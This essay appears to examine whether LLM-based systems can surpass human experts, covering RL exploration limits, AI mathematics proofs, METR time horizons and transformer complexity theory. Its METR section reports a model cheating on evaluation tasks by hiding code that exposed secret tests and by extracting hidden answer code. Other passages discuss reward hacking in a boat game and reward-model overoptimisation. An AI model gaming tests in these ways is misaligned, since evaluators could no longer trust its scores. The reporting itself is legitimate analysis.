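The trained model does far better than the base model with one attempt, equally well with about 69, and far worse with 256. The trained model is therefore more useful to someone who reads a single answer, while the base model is more useful to someone who can run 256 attempts and has a program that reliably picks out the correct answer.

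### Where base models overtake trained ones

Yue and colleagues ran this comparison on open models, mainly from the Qwen2.5 family, with 7 billion to 32 billion weights. The tests covered maths, programming and questions about images. The maths tests ranged from school word problems to AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard competition problems. For the hardest tests, they drew 1,024 answers per problem.

The trained models solved more problems with one attempt at each, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of university-level science problems, the largest base model solved about 9 percent more of the problems at 128 attempts than its trained version. On AIME 2024, a base model with 7 billion weights solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. After training, it solved 19, all of them among the original 23.

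The researchers also followed a model through training on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others. All scores are percentages.

| Training steps | pass@1, practised problems | pass@256, practised problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

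From step 150 to step 450, the model's score with one attempt per problem rose 16 points on the problems it practised but only 3 on new ones. During these steps it was probably learning those 2,000 problems more than it was learning mathematics, and most of the fall in pass@256 on new problems happened then. With shorter training, the fall is small or absent. When Yue and colleagues compared six RL algorithms, pass@256 on new problems was between 67.0 and 69.7 percent after training, and three of the six finished slightly above the base model's 69.1. These results fit RL leaving the set of solvable problems roughly unchanged better than they fit RL shrinking it.

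Yue and colleagues also studied distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a stronger model's written solutions. They examined a 7-billion-weight model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. It did better than its base model no matter how many attempts each was given, so a network of that size could solve more problems than the base model did. RL had failed to provide examples of the solutions the base model was missing.

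### Why a model can't learn from answers it never produces

The formula for the advantage explains the difficulty. If all eight attempts fail, the average reward is 0, so every attempt's advantage is 0 and the problem has no effect on the weights. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that a model therefore learns least from the problems it most needs to learn from. If a model solves a problem 1 percent of the time, about one in 13 groups of eight attempts will include a success. If it solves the problem once in 10,000 attempts, about one group in 1,250 will.

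Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, write the goal of training as earning reward while staying close to the base model. If q(y) is the base model's probability of answer y and R(y) is its reward, the trained model's probabilities π(y) should maximise the average of

R(y) − (1/β) log[π(y) / q(y)]

where a larger β allows more departure from the base model. The solution is to multiply the probability of every correct answer by e^β and then rescale everything to add up to 1. Suppose that e^β is 1,000. A problem that the base model solves 1 percent of the time rises to 91 percent. A problem that it solves once in a billion attempts rises to one in a million, which nobody would notice. No answer has a probability of exactly zero, so the limit is what a model can reach with a realistic number of samples.

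That calculation assumes perfect training, which would raise success on every problem, so it can't explain why trained models fail on some problems that the base model could solve. Those failures occur because real training uses few samples and changes weights that all problems share.

The shared weights can also help. A model may never solve a hard problem at first, but practice on easier problems can improve a step that the hard one needs and raise the odds of solving it from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000. Training will then occasionally produce a success, which it can reinforce. So the argument that a model can't be rewarded for what it never samples is right about a single update, but it doesn't determine what the model will be able to do after thousands of updates.

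### Lucky answers

One objection to pass@k is that it counts lucky guesses as successes. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses on a given problem have a 64 percent chance of including the right answer.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted an answer only if the reasoning behind it was also correct. Another language model judged the reasoning several times for each answer, and the researchers checked some of its judgments by hand. They compared a base model with 32 billion weights to a version trained by RL. The base model caught up as usual on the ordinary measure, but on the stricter one the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 up to 1,024 attempts. The gap was especially clear on AIME 2025, which was published after the base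 model's training data was collected.

Luck probably explains much of the base models' apparent strength on AIME, but it doesn't fully account for Yue and colleagues' result. They had checked by hand the hardest AIME problems that their base model solved, and in five of six clear cases at least one solution was sound. They also found that the base model overtook the trained one in programming, where an answer has to pass a whole set of tests and is very unlikely to do so by luck. Wen and colleagues found that training brought no benefit on Minerva, where many problems are about physics and the model had trained only on maths.

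### Longer training

Yue and colleagues' models were trained for hundreds of steps. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model called ProRL for over 2,000 steps, on logic puzzles and science as well as maths and code. They reported that ProRL solved some tasks that the base model failed no matter how many attempts it made.

Wu's team, which includes several of the same researchers, later compared the models problem by problem, drawing up to 16,384 answers for each. The second version of ProRL solved 48 problems that its base model never solved, but failed on 175 that the base model had solved. Both models solved 2,388 problems, and neither solved 793. The gains are real but few, and most of the benefit was reliability. On one set of hard graph-colouring puzzles, ProRL was right on the first attempt 96 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent for the base model, and both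 reached 100 percent with 2,048 attempts.

*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that both sides are right about different stages of RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It shows that the expected change in the score of a possible next token is proportional to the token's current probability, so the scores of rare tokens, even good ones, hardly change at first. For example, a model might have three options: a familiar one that earns some reward, a rare one that earns more and a worthless one. Early training shifts probability from the worthless option to the familiar one. Once the familiar option dominates, its probability has little room left to grow, and occasional trials of the rare option start to make that option more likely.

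The simulation supports this, but its result depends on the rare option earning more. When a checker gives every correct answer a score of 1, a rare solution earns no more than a familiar one, so there is much less to drive the second stage. Yao and colleagues say that other terms in the algorithm create differences between correct answers, but this effect is weaker.

Their experiments suggest a more practical remedy, which is to change GRPO so that it makes worse-than-average answers less likely without making good ones more likely. This leaves more probability for alternatives. On AIME 2025, the base model and ordinary GRPO both solved 14 of 30 problems within 256 attempts, and the changed version solved 20. With one attempt, the two trained models scored almost the same, at 9.2 and 9.5 percent. Six more problems on one exam isn't much evidence, but it suggests that some of the lost variety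 comes from the algorithm and that a small change can restore it.

### Giving the model a first success

Cai and colleagues tackled the problem of groups in which every answer fails. They sampled 256 answers from the model for each training problem to find those it solved rarely or never. A stronger model wrote worked solutions to between 20 and 43 of these, and the researchers trained the original model on them before resuming RL. They repeated the process three times, each time looking for the problems that the model now solved rarely or never.

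Across five models and three maths tests, the curriculum raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5. The base models had left 538 problems unsolved within 256 attempts. After training with the curriculum, the models solved 226 of these, but failed on 38 that the base models had solved. With one base model, Qwen3-8B, however, ordinary RL raised pass@256 on all three tests and beat the curriculum on two of them.

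Some of the improvement may have come from learning to cope with the researchers' set-up. In their tests, the base version of a distilled DeepSeek model solved none of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at the first attempt and only 5 within 256 attempts. DeepSeek had reported a score of 86 percent at the first attempt for the same model. Something in the researchers' set-up, perhaps a tight limit on answer length, must have hidden most of what the model could do.

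The method also needs more than RL, because the first successes came from a teacher. This works for a small model, but the strongest model has no stronger one to learn from. Its developers would need another source of first successes, such as human experts, hints or easier versions of the same problem. DeepMind used easier versions to train AlphaProof, which writes proofs that a program can check. When a problem was too hard, AlphaProof generated many variations on it and trained on those first.

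### How far the results extend

The disagreement about AIME is partly about the measure, since requiring sound reasoning changes which model is ahead. The ProRL results suggest that the amount and variety of training also matter. New solutions made up 3.6 percent of the second version's successes outside maths and only 0.7 percent within it, which makes sense if the base model had already seen a lot of maths. The choice of model matters too. In 2025 Rulin Shao and colleagues trained a Qwen maths model with random rewards, unrelated to whether its answers were right, and its score on a standard test still rose by 21 points, compared with 29 with correct rewards. Other model families did not benefit in the same way. Many of the experiments in this dispute use Qwen models, so they may overstate how much RL merely brings out abilities the base model already has.

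All of the language models in these comparisons had 32 billion weights or fewer, and the leading companies' models are much larger. Size probably affects exploration. DeepSeek applied RL directly to a base model with 671 billion weights, and its score on AIME 2024 with one attempt per problem rose from 16 to 71 percent. Wen and colleagues note that the same recipe did not work well on a model with 32 billion. A better base model succeeds more often on hard problems, so RL has more to reinforce. But we can't tell from one-attempt scores whether the larger model gained new abilities, and outsiders can't run the full comparison on most frontier models because the companies don't release the base versions. A model of any size learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail, but we can't tell from small models how hard a problem must be before a large model fails every attempt.

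### When there is no reliable check

Checking who won a game of Go measures the actual goal, but most checks measure only a stand-in for the goal, and training pushes a program towards whatever passes the check. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program on a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets again and again. It scored about 20 percent higher than human players without finishing the race.

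Checking a final answer has a similar weakness. Wen and colleagues prove that rewarding correct answers also promotes correct reasoning, as long as sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than unsound reasoning. It usually does, but the reward favors sound reasoning only weakly. In their training run, the model came to answer most of the easier practice questions correctly nearly every time, yet a substantial share of those correct answers still rested on flawed reasoning. On those questions, sound and flawed reasoning earned nearly the same reward, so further training did little to favor sound reasoning.

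No program can verify that an essay, a legal strategy or a business plan is good, so developers use human ratings or a model trained to predict them. People can often recognise work that they couldn't have produced, so training on their ratings doesn't limit a model to what people can produce. Leike and colleagues' proposal for learning rewards from human judgement relied on this ability. But the ratings can only reflect differences that the judges can see. A rater who can't follow either of two proofs will prefer the more convincing one, and training will then produce proofs that are convincing but not necessarily correct.

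Leo Gao and colleagues measured the effect in 2022. They used one model in place of a human judge, trained a second to predict the first model's scores, and then optimised answers against the second. The predicted score kept rising, but the first model's actual score rose for a while and then fell.

### Which future designs would share these limits

Reinforcement learning on a language model works only if the model sometimes succeeds and there is a reliable way to recognise success. Both requirements come from learning by trial and error, not from transformers or text prediction. They would also apply to a robot that learns by acting, or to a system that plans with a learned model of the world, if it learned this way.

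Some AI designs could explore much better than others. A search like AlphaGo Zero's finds good moves that the network alone would miss, whereas ordinary RL on a language model only samples what the model already tends to write. Starting without human data removes the bias towards familiar solutions, but outside games it makes the first success much harder to find. A future system might do better by starting from human knowledge and then searching more widely.

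People have to meet the same two requirements. Chemists need someone to run the experiment, and researchers in fields without decisive tests can argue over the same questions for centuries. So these limits don't prevent machines from surpassing people, but they make it easier in some fields than in others. The time and money each trial takes matter as much as the clarity of the result. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days. At one laboratory experiment a day, the same number of trials would take more than 13,000 years, so a machine trying to learn chemistry would need many laboratories, a very good simulation or a way to learn much more from each trial.

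## How systems built on LLMs compare with human experts

Experiments can test step 1 of the argument, that LLMs cannot exceed human intelligence. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can recognise success. As this would suggest, the strongest challenge to step 1 comes from mathematics, where a computer can check a proof line by line. LLM-based systems do less well at work that only an experienced person can judge, and at long tasks that they must get right nearly every time.

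### Hard problems with known answers

FrontierMath is a set of original maths problems that the research institute Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians, and Tier 4 is its hardest group. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved 13 percent of Tier 4 in one run in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. About a year later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a corrected version of the set and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87.8 percent, according to figures that the software company Vellum took from OpenAI's launch announcement.

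OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 problems in the earlier version, with their solutions. This is a fair reason for suspicion, but it can't explain the whole score. A score of 97.6 percent is possible only on a test of at least 41 problems, so Astra must also have solved problems outside those 28.

The comparison with people is indirect. Somebody had to know the answer to each problem to set it, so no single problem is beyond the best specialist. But the problems come from many branches of mathematics, and few mathematicians work in more than a handful. Astra's score is therefore evidence that it has the range of many specialists, a range no individual has, but not that it can go further than they can.

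### Problems that nobody had solved

Open problems are a stricter test. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, left hundreds of them. Thomas Bloom, who catalogues them, picked 68 that were still open in August 2026 and that he considered especially difficult and interesting. A person who solved one could expect to publish the solution in a high-level journal.

In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) turned the 68 problems into a benchmark in which every model gets one attempt per problem, $300 of computing and 72 hours. The model has no internet access and must write its proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Lean's kernel, a small checking program, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before.

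Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that Astra solved two problems and the other four models solved none. One of the two solutions was a counterexample that took 15 hours and cost $218. Epoch then gave Astra larger budgets and repeated attempts, which raised its total to five problems and the cost to more than $220,000. Another 172 attempts on the remaining problems all failed. Astra solved one problem in all six attempts, but two others in only one attempt out of three.

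Two out of 68 is a low score, though almost any mathematician would score zero, even with a year instead of three days. The test is also harder than the mathematics alone because proofs must be written in Lean. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, on distances between points in the plane, its written proof was 18 pages long, but the Lean version was 1.2 million lines, mostly because it relied on a deep theorem that nobody had yet translated into Lean.

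By 29 October the number of solved problems had risen to 17, according to the benchmark's page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which counts solutions from anyone. Many of the solutions came from 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which OpenAI published on 6 October in 372 groups of related results. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. If each manuscript answered one problem, OpenAI published nothing on more than four-fifths of the problems.

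Many of the manuscripts came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI had good reason to supply them. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), OpenAI's vice president for science, Kevin Weil, claimed in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. Bloom pointed out that GPT-5 had only found solutions in existing papers that he hadn't known about. A Lean proof rules out faulty reasoning, but SiliconANGLE notes that a mathematician must still confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original problem and judge whether the result matters.

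### The famous problems and who has checked them

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of seven Millennium Prize Problems. One of them asks whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, always keep a smooth flow smooth. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that an internal system had proved that they do not. It published a written proof and a Lean proof.

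A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge compared the paper with the Lean code and reported in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) that the code is not a faithful translation of the paper, which in places claims more than the code proves. The computer check therefore does not show whether the paper is right. Hansen still thinks the code contains a correct solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), and OpenAI concedes that its models may have produced two different proofs.

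In late October OpenAI claimed to have solved half of another Millennium problem by proving that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe subatomic forces, is mathematically sound. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that a committee of five outside physicists convened by OpenAI accepted the result on 10 November, after checking that the Lean code addressed the right problem. The 1,147-page written proof was still unpublished, and the committee said "we do not claim to fully understand" it. The proof does not address the other half of the problem, which is about the masses of the particles that the theory predicts.

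The most thoroughly checked result is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, developed the proof with Claude and released it on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code, and two tools had confirmed that it proves the hypothesis exactly as experts had already written it in Lean's standard library. Several proof checkers, written independently in different programming languages, had accepted every step.

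A week earlier, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had expected a proof around 2035, as Zvi recounts in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Mathematicians are still far from fully understanding the proof. Alpöge himself does not yet understand all of its arguments, according to *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). The Clay Institute will consider a prize only if mathematicians generally accept the result, and no sooner than two years after publication.

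The claims continue to appear faster than people can review them. On 23 November OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof of a 1979 conjecture about which formulas computers can evaluate efficiently. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that three separate checkers accepted Anthropic's version but no full review by mathematicians was on record.

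### Persuasion and research

Researchers test systems in mathematics on problems people have failed to solve, but in persuasion they can put people and machines in the same contest. In June 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford University, reported that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The study was a preprint and had not yet been peer reviewed, but neither institution sells the models. An earlier study led by Hackenburg, published in *Science* in 2025, found that the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make their claims less accurate.

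LLM agents have done worse at research. In July 2026 Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had written the papers rejected both resulting studies. A run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had much the same result. Two cases are a very small sample, and researchers who have already answered a question in their own way may judge other answers harshly. OpenAI has also since released stronger models, first GPT-6 Astra and then GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi reviews in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

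METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found a similar weakness in newer models. It asked them to design new tests of AI ability, and its researchers considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Neither task has an answer that a program can check, so developers have no easily computed reward to train on.

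### How long a task, and how reliably

METR is better known for measuring time horizons. It times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and plots a model's success rate against the time each task took a person. The 50 percent horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. This horizon had been doubling about every four months, and forecasters relied on it heavily.

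METR's time horizon has become hard to interpret, partly because its tasks are now too easy for the best models. In May 2026 METR called values above 16 hours unreliable. Models also cheat on the tasks. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, it detected cheating more often than with any public model it had run on the same agent software. In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that exposed the secret tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The measured horizon therefore depends heavily on how METR treats such runs. OpenAI also had the right to approve METR's post before publication, so the evaluation was not fully independent.

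METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November, with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is down to about 3.6 months.

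A horizon of a week sounds like the ability to replace an employee for a week, but it is much less than that if the model fails half the time. Suppose a system runs the same small risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of work. Its chance of finishing a task of length t is then

P = 2^(−t/h)

where h is the 50 percent horizon. If h is 40 hours, the system finishes 80 percent of tasks that take a person 13 hours, and 99 percent of tasks that take 35 minutes. The measured drop has been steeper. In METR's original study, from 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50 percent horizon of 59 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of about 15, which is a quarter of the longer figure, whereas the formula gives about a third.

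People also make mistakes that cause them to fail a task, but METR's measure does not compare their failure rate with the model's. METR uses the time people take on a task only to grade its difficulty. A model with a time horizon of a week could therefore be more or less reliable than the people who were timed.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the horizons also exaggerate what models can do in a real workplace. He uses data from inside OpenAI and Google, where research tasks are messier than benchmark tasks. He finds that the length of task OpenAI's models could handle at 80 percent success grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. Part of this gap could be because staff trust better models with harder work, which would lower the models' success rate. Even so, real work includes vague instructions and half-documented systems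 that benchmark tasks leave out, so Naam's figures are probably the better guide to what a model can do unsupervised.

LLM-based systems have the same difficulty with long sequences of actions on a computer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using ordinary software, compared with 65.7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both figures are the company's own. Even a small error rate at each step can make a long task likely to fail. An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time, and never notices its mistakes, completes only 37 percent of tasks with 100 steps. To complete 80 percent, it would need to get each step right 99.8 percent of the time.

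### What deserves the credit

The systems that produced these results were all trained with RL as well as text prediction, and many could also run programs, keep notes, launch further agents or use a checker that rejected bad proofs. Someone who believes that text prediction is limited can therefore accept every result and attribute it to these additions.

Two scores from the same day show how much the software around a model can contribute. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. When the ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit that runs it, tested Astra, the model scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard software and 99.9 percent with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's input. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, Astra also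 needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels.

The network was the same both times, so the 37-point gap must come from how the software used it. The likely reason is memory, because a long game produces more text than the model can read at once, and a crude summary may drop the clue that explains the rules. Vellum describes how Astra can keep notes and search its earlier text in OpenAI's coding software, whereas older models there repeatedly compressed everything into one summary. Better notes wouldn't solve the games for a model that couldn't reason about them, so it makes little sense to credit either the network or the software alone. A low score with one set-up may therefore not reveal a limit of the network.

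OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof took a large swarm of agents and reportedly millions of dollars of computing, but a single agent with a single prompt produced nearly all of the 722 mathematical manuscripts, as the Indian Express reports. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Much of the ability must therefore lie in the trained network. It is still unknown how much of that ability comes from predicting text and how much from RL.

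The machine's contribution can also be hard to separate from that of the people working with it. In the announcement that Zvi quotes, Alpöge writes that he wanted to combine two ideas from a simplified setting and steered the work on the Riemann hypothesis from there to the right analogous situation, but that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". His account is candid, but it is the only one, and he works for the company that makes Claude. He almost certainly wouldn't have finished without Claude, which might have found nothing if he hadn't steered it. A proof by such a pair refutes the idea that LLMs can only repeat what people know, but it is weaker evidence about what an LLM could do without guidance.

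Other disputes are about whether AI results relied on earlier human work. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, an academic suggested that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof may have drawn on his unpublished ideas, but OpenAI denies this. In September, Anthropic said that Claude had helped to discover a new enzyme system. A group in Copenhagen replied that it had been studying the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If so, Claude may have helped to combine known facts rather than discover something new. A Lean checker can't help settle these disputes, because it can verify that a proof is correct but can't show where the ideas came from.

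### Which bars the systems have passed

Cropley estimates that the creativity of LLMs tops out at the level of an average person. At least in mathematics, that is hard to reconcile with a system built on LLMs that has settled questions mathematicians had left open for decades.

The next comparison is with the best expert in a single field, and LLM-based systems have surpassed that expert at proving theorems. The Riemann result is the clearest case, since independent groups checked it and no mathematician had managed it in 167 years. Persuasion may be a second case if the June study holds up. Whether systems have surpassed the best mathematicians at mathematics as a whole is disputable, because mathematicians also choose problems, explain results and recognise which ones matter. On 24 November OpenAI published a long proof about multiplying matrices. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old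 computer science problem* reports that Ryan Williams of MIT and Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University noticed that one of the proof's intermediate steps, if correct, would answer a different question that had been open since the early 1970s. OpenAI had not mentioned this implication, and nobody has yet fully verified the step.

No system yet meets Hassabis's bar of matching all human abilities at the highest level. The failed research studies and the results on METR's tasks that call for judgement are enough to show this, even without considering physical skills. Compared with organised groups of people, systems have a mixed record. They have now solved particular problems that an entire profession could not, but they learned from that profession's published work. OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof, for example, builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. No system has yet run a field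 of research on its own, with its own questions and standards.

These results leave a defender of step 1 with two options. One is to rely on the higher bars. LLM-based systems still fall short of those, but step 1 requires that they always will, and present failures can't establish that. In 2025, for example, GPT-5 Pro's 13 percent on Tier 4 would have looked like good evidence of a limit.

We can also read step 1 narrowly, as a claim about text prediction with nothing added. This may well be true, and the proof about imitation gives it some support. But narrowing step 1 makes it harder to defend step 2, which extends the limits of LLMs to every other kind of AI. A text predictor with RL, memory and a proof checker is another kind of AI, and such systems have already proved theorems that no person could.

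## Whether a different network would change the limits

Many people who think LLMs are a dead end blame the transformer and expect another kind of network to do better. They can point to theorems about what a transformer can't compute, and to LeCun's argument that small mistakes accumulate until a long answer is almost certain to be wrong.

### What a transformer can compute in one pass

A transformer with 80 layers does 80 rounds of computation to choose each token, whether the input is ten words long or ten thousand. It works on all positions at once, so a longer input adds work to each round without adding rounds.

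*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) turned this into a theorem by comparing transformers with circuits made of threshold gates. A threshold gate takes many yes-or-no inputs and outputs 1 if at least k of them are 1, for some fixed k. For example, a single gate can compute whether most of a million votes are yes. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. TC⁰ is the class of problems that threshold circuits can solve when the depth stays the same for inputs of every length and the number of gates grows no faster than some power of the length. Roughly, these are the problems that enough processors working in parallel could solve in a fixed time. Multiplying and sorting numbers are in TC⁰.

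Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰ if it has to answer in one pass. They assumed that the precision of the numbers inside the network grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. That is enough for one number to record a position in the text, but not to hold the whole of a long text. Earlier proofs that transformers could compute anything had assumed infinite precision, which no real machine has.

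The theorem is about what happens as inputs grow without bound, so it doesn't rule out a real transformer solving a problem outside TC⁰ for every input up to some length.

### Five cups

Five cups stand in a row, with a ball under the cup in position 5. Someone swaps the cups in positions 1 and 3, then those in 3 and 5, then those in 2 and 4. The ball ends up in position 3. If the first two swaps happen in the opposite order, it ends up in position 1.

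The problem is hard to do in parallel because the order matters. By contrast, to know whether a light is on after a thousand people have passed its switch, you only need to count how many of them flipped it, and threshold gates are good at counting.

One person following the cups needs 1,000 steps for 1,000 swaps, but a large team can finish in ten rounds. In the first round, each member combines two neighbouring swaps into a single rearrangement of the cups, which leaves 500 rearrangements. The team then combines those in pairs, round after round, until one is left. Doubling the number of swaps adds only one round. NC¹ is the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve with a depth that grows in the same way, logarithmically with the size of the input.

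For four cups, there is a known method that takes the same number of rounds for any number of swaps, but nobody knows one for five or more. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) explains that tracking five or more cups is "NC¹-complete", so every other task in the class NC¹ can be converted into it. A method with a fixed number of rounds would therefore work for all of them, and most complexity theorists believe that none exists. They have not proved it, so the claim that a transformer can't track five cups in one pass rests on a conjecture.

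Following the values of variables through a computer program can be just as hard, and so can tracking a chess position from a record that gives only the squares each piece moved from and to. But the number of layers needed grows only logarithmically with the number of swaps. If every layer did one round of pairing, 20 layers would be enough for about a million swaps. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why a model with many more layers loses track after a few dozen swaps.

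### Writing the steps down

The theorem also assumes that the model answers immediately. With a chain of thought, the model can write down where the cups are after each swap. Each line depends only on the previous line and the next swap, so a few layers are enough to look it up. Every token the model writes goes back through all the layers, so the computation gets longer as the text does. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) states that the network's depth limits how many operations it can do one after another without written steps, but that with T written steps it can do about T.

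Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much computing power a given number of steps buys. Let n be the length of the input and t(n) the number of tokens the model writes before it answers. CoT(t(n)) is the class of problems that some transformer can solve with that many tokens, and TIME(t(n)) is the class that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in about t(n) steps. Leaving out logarithmic factors, they proved that

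TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ TIME(t(n)² + n²)

where ⊆ means that the class on the right contains everything in the class on the left. Each token the model writes is therefore worth at least one step of a computer. What this allows depends on how the number of tokens grows with the input.

| Tokens written before the answer | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Little more, and probably not whether a route exists through a network of one-way streets |
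| About n | Everything that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can solve, including the five cups |
| Up to some power of n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than some power of n |

The last row covers most of what practical software does. Some problems remain out of reach, as they do for other computers.

These results require a slightly modified transformer, and they can be impractical to use because the number of tokens can grow as the cube of the input length. A looped transformer can take extra steps without putting them into words, by running the same layers several times before it produces a token. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites proofs that looping can do any deterministic computation that a chain of thought can do in the same number of steps, and that it can do more when the number of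 steps grows only logarithmically with the input length.

### What training finds

These theorems are all about whether suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, measured how many examples different networks need to learn to add up a list of numbers and give the remainder after division by m. For the list 2, 1, 0, 3, 4 and m = 5, the total is 10 and the answer is 0. The order of the numbers doesn't matter, so the task is in TC⁰ and the theorem doesn't rule out a transformer doing it.

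One study used more than 200,000 training runs to compare a six-layer transformer with recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and update a memory of fixed size. When the networks saw only the final answers, the transformer failed on everything except very short lists and small values of m. Single-layer recurrent networks learned much longer lists from orders of magnitude fewer examples.

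The results changed when the training examples included the running totals (2, 3, 3, 1, 0 in the example above). With m = 5 and lists of up to 20 numbers, the transformer needed about 1,700 examples if it wrote the totals after reading the whole list, but about 2 million if it had to give each total as soon as it read the matching number. In the first format, it could look back at the total it had just written. Recurrent networks did better with the second format, because the first required them to remember the whole list before they could start, and their memory was too small.

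Ebrahimi and colleagues also found that the transformer learned a largely separate solution for each list length, so practice on lists of ten numbers barely helped with lists of eleven and sometimes hurt. A recurrent network applies the same update at every step, so what it learns on short lists carries over to longer ones. A transformer can therefore struggle with long counts because of how it learns, even when its layers could do the computation. These were small networks trained from scratch on one task, and a large language model that has seen a lot of worked arithmetic may start from a much better position.

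### State-space models and the same old limit

A network that updates a memory as it reads looks like the obvious replacement. State-space models, of which Mamba is the best known, work like this. Their memory is a list of numbers h, and for each new token x they compute

hᵢ = Aᵢhᵢ₋₁ + Bᵢxᵢ

where A and B are matrices, or tables of numbers. A determines how the old memory feeds into the new one. It seems natural to store the cups' positions in h and let each swap update them.

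Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) proved in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* that the common state-space models can't track arbitrarily long sequences of swaps, if the usual conjecture is right. In an earlier model called S4, the matrix A is the same for every token. In Mamba, A depends on the token but is diagonal, so it can only scale each number in the memory up or down. Doubling a number and then tripling it gives the same result as tripling and then doubling it, so the product of such matrices doesn't depend on their order. Both models are confined to TC⁰, like the transformer.

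Either of two changes to the update removes the limit. The first is to apply a non-linear function to the memory at every step, which gives an old-fashioned recurrent network. This network can follow the cups indefinitely, but it trains slowly because its steps are hard to run in parallel. The second is to let the whole matrix A depend on the token, so each swap can have its own matrix. A computer can still multiply these matrices in pairs, as the team did with the cups, so training stays fast.

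Merrill and colleagues then trained the networks to combine rearrangements of five objects and looked for the fewest layers that gave over 90 percent accuracy. The recurrent network and the state-space model with the second change needed one layer, however long the sequence. The transformer, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the sequences grew, although S4 and Mamba often needed fewer than the transformer.

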